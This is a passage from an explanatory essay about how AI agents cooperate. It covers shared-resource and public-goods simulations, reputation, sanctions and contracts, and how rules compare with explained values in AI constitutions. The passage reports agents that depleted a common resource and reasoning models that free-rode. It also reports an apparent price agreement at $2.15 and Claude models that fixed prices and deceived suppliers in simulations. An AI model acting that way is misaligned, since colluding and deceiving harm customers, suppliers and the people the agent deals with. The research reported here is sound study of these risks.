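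Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best model avoided this in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The researchers blamed poor reasoning about long-term effects. Agents did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and they also did better when they could talk to each other.

These models are now old, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests that models with stronger reasoning don't automatically cooperate more. In a public goods game in which agents could choose to join a group that punished free riders, some ordinary language models cooperated steadily, while models trained to reason at length often kept their money. Better reasoning helps an agent see both that overfishing will ruin the lake and that it can profit from others' restraint.

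### Reputations, contracts and sanctions

If designers can't rely on individual agents to cooperate, they can change the setting instead, as human institutions do to help strangers cooperate. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and their colleagues have developed this approach. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues argue that appropriate behavior depends on the setting and a person's role in it, and that communities maintain these conventions through approval and disapproval. On this view, no single set of manners would suit an agent everywhere. For example, an employee may breach trust by giving a discount that would be generous coming from the shop's owner.

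Sanctions can help agents learn conventions. Köster and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that gathered berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble learning which berries to avoid. They learned more easily when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and agents could punish violators. Adding a pointless taboo against a harmless berry helped further, because it gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing violations. A group could learn to enforce a harmful rule in the same way.

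Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether reputation helps AI agents cooperate. Agents decided how much to give to partners after learning how those partners had treated others, and each new generation inherited the most successful agents' strategies. Cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among copies of GPT-4o, so a record of each other's conduct was not enough by itself. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude agents did even better, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit.

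Contracts can sustain cooperation without any memory of past conduct. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree to binding payments that depended on what each agent did. In the prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, suppose anyone who defects must pay the partner 1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2, while defecting yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while defecting yields 0 because the two payments cancel.

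All three remedies need someone to identify the agents and enforce the outcome. The vending machine simulation had a management address for complaints, but complaining changed nothing. Contracts between sellers can also hurt outsiders. Making the $2.15 agreement binding, for example, would have hurt customers.

### Detailed rules or explained values

A developer can't write a separate rule for every shop, market and social network. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, in 2023, was largely a list of principles. The version published in January 2026 explains at length how the company wants Claude to behave and why. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

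The constitution also distinguishes the people Claude acts for from the other people it deals with. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An agent that understood this would have reason to refuse a customer's plea for a discount and not to lie to a supplier.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The new version groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to what people intend, and drops much of the earlier detail about style. OpenAI argues that capable models need judgement for cases their instructions do not cover, but the new version keeps firm limits and human oversight.

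The main argument for explaining values to a model is that it can learn the wrong lesson from a rule, as happened when Li and colleagues trained one on rules alone. Explanations may help a model recognize which features of a new setting matter.

Predictable rules let people know in advance what an agent will do, and let an inspector check whether it complied. Rules can also resist persuasion. Suppose a customer has a 2 per cent chance of talking an agent into giving him a free item each time he tries. After 50 attempts, the chance that he has succeeded at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A checkout program that can't set a price of zero will refuse him every time.

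The same program would refuse a free replacement to a customer who had bought sour milk. A shop could let the agent use its judgement on small refunds and send larger ones to a person. According to Anthropic's constitution, firm rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious, judgement may be unreliable, or flexibility would invite manipulation. At least the last condition applies to a shop that anyone can try to trick.

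There is little evidence yet on how AI agents trained on explained values behave in business. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution that explains its values, but Claude models released after January 2026 fixed prices and deceived suppliers in simulations. Their instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, so this isn't evidence that the explanations made them worse. Researchers could test the effect of explanations by training copies of one model on rules alone, explained values alone, or both, then having them run the same shop with honest customers, swindlers and suppliers they could cheat.
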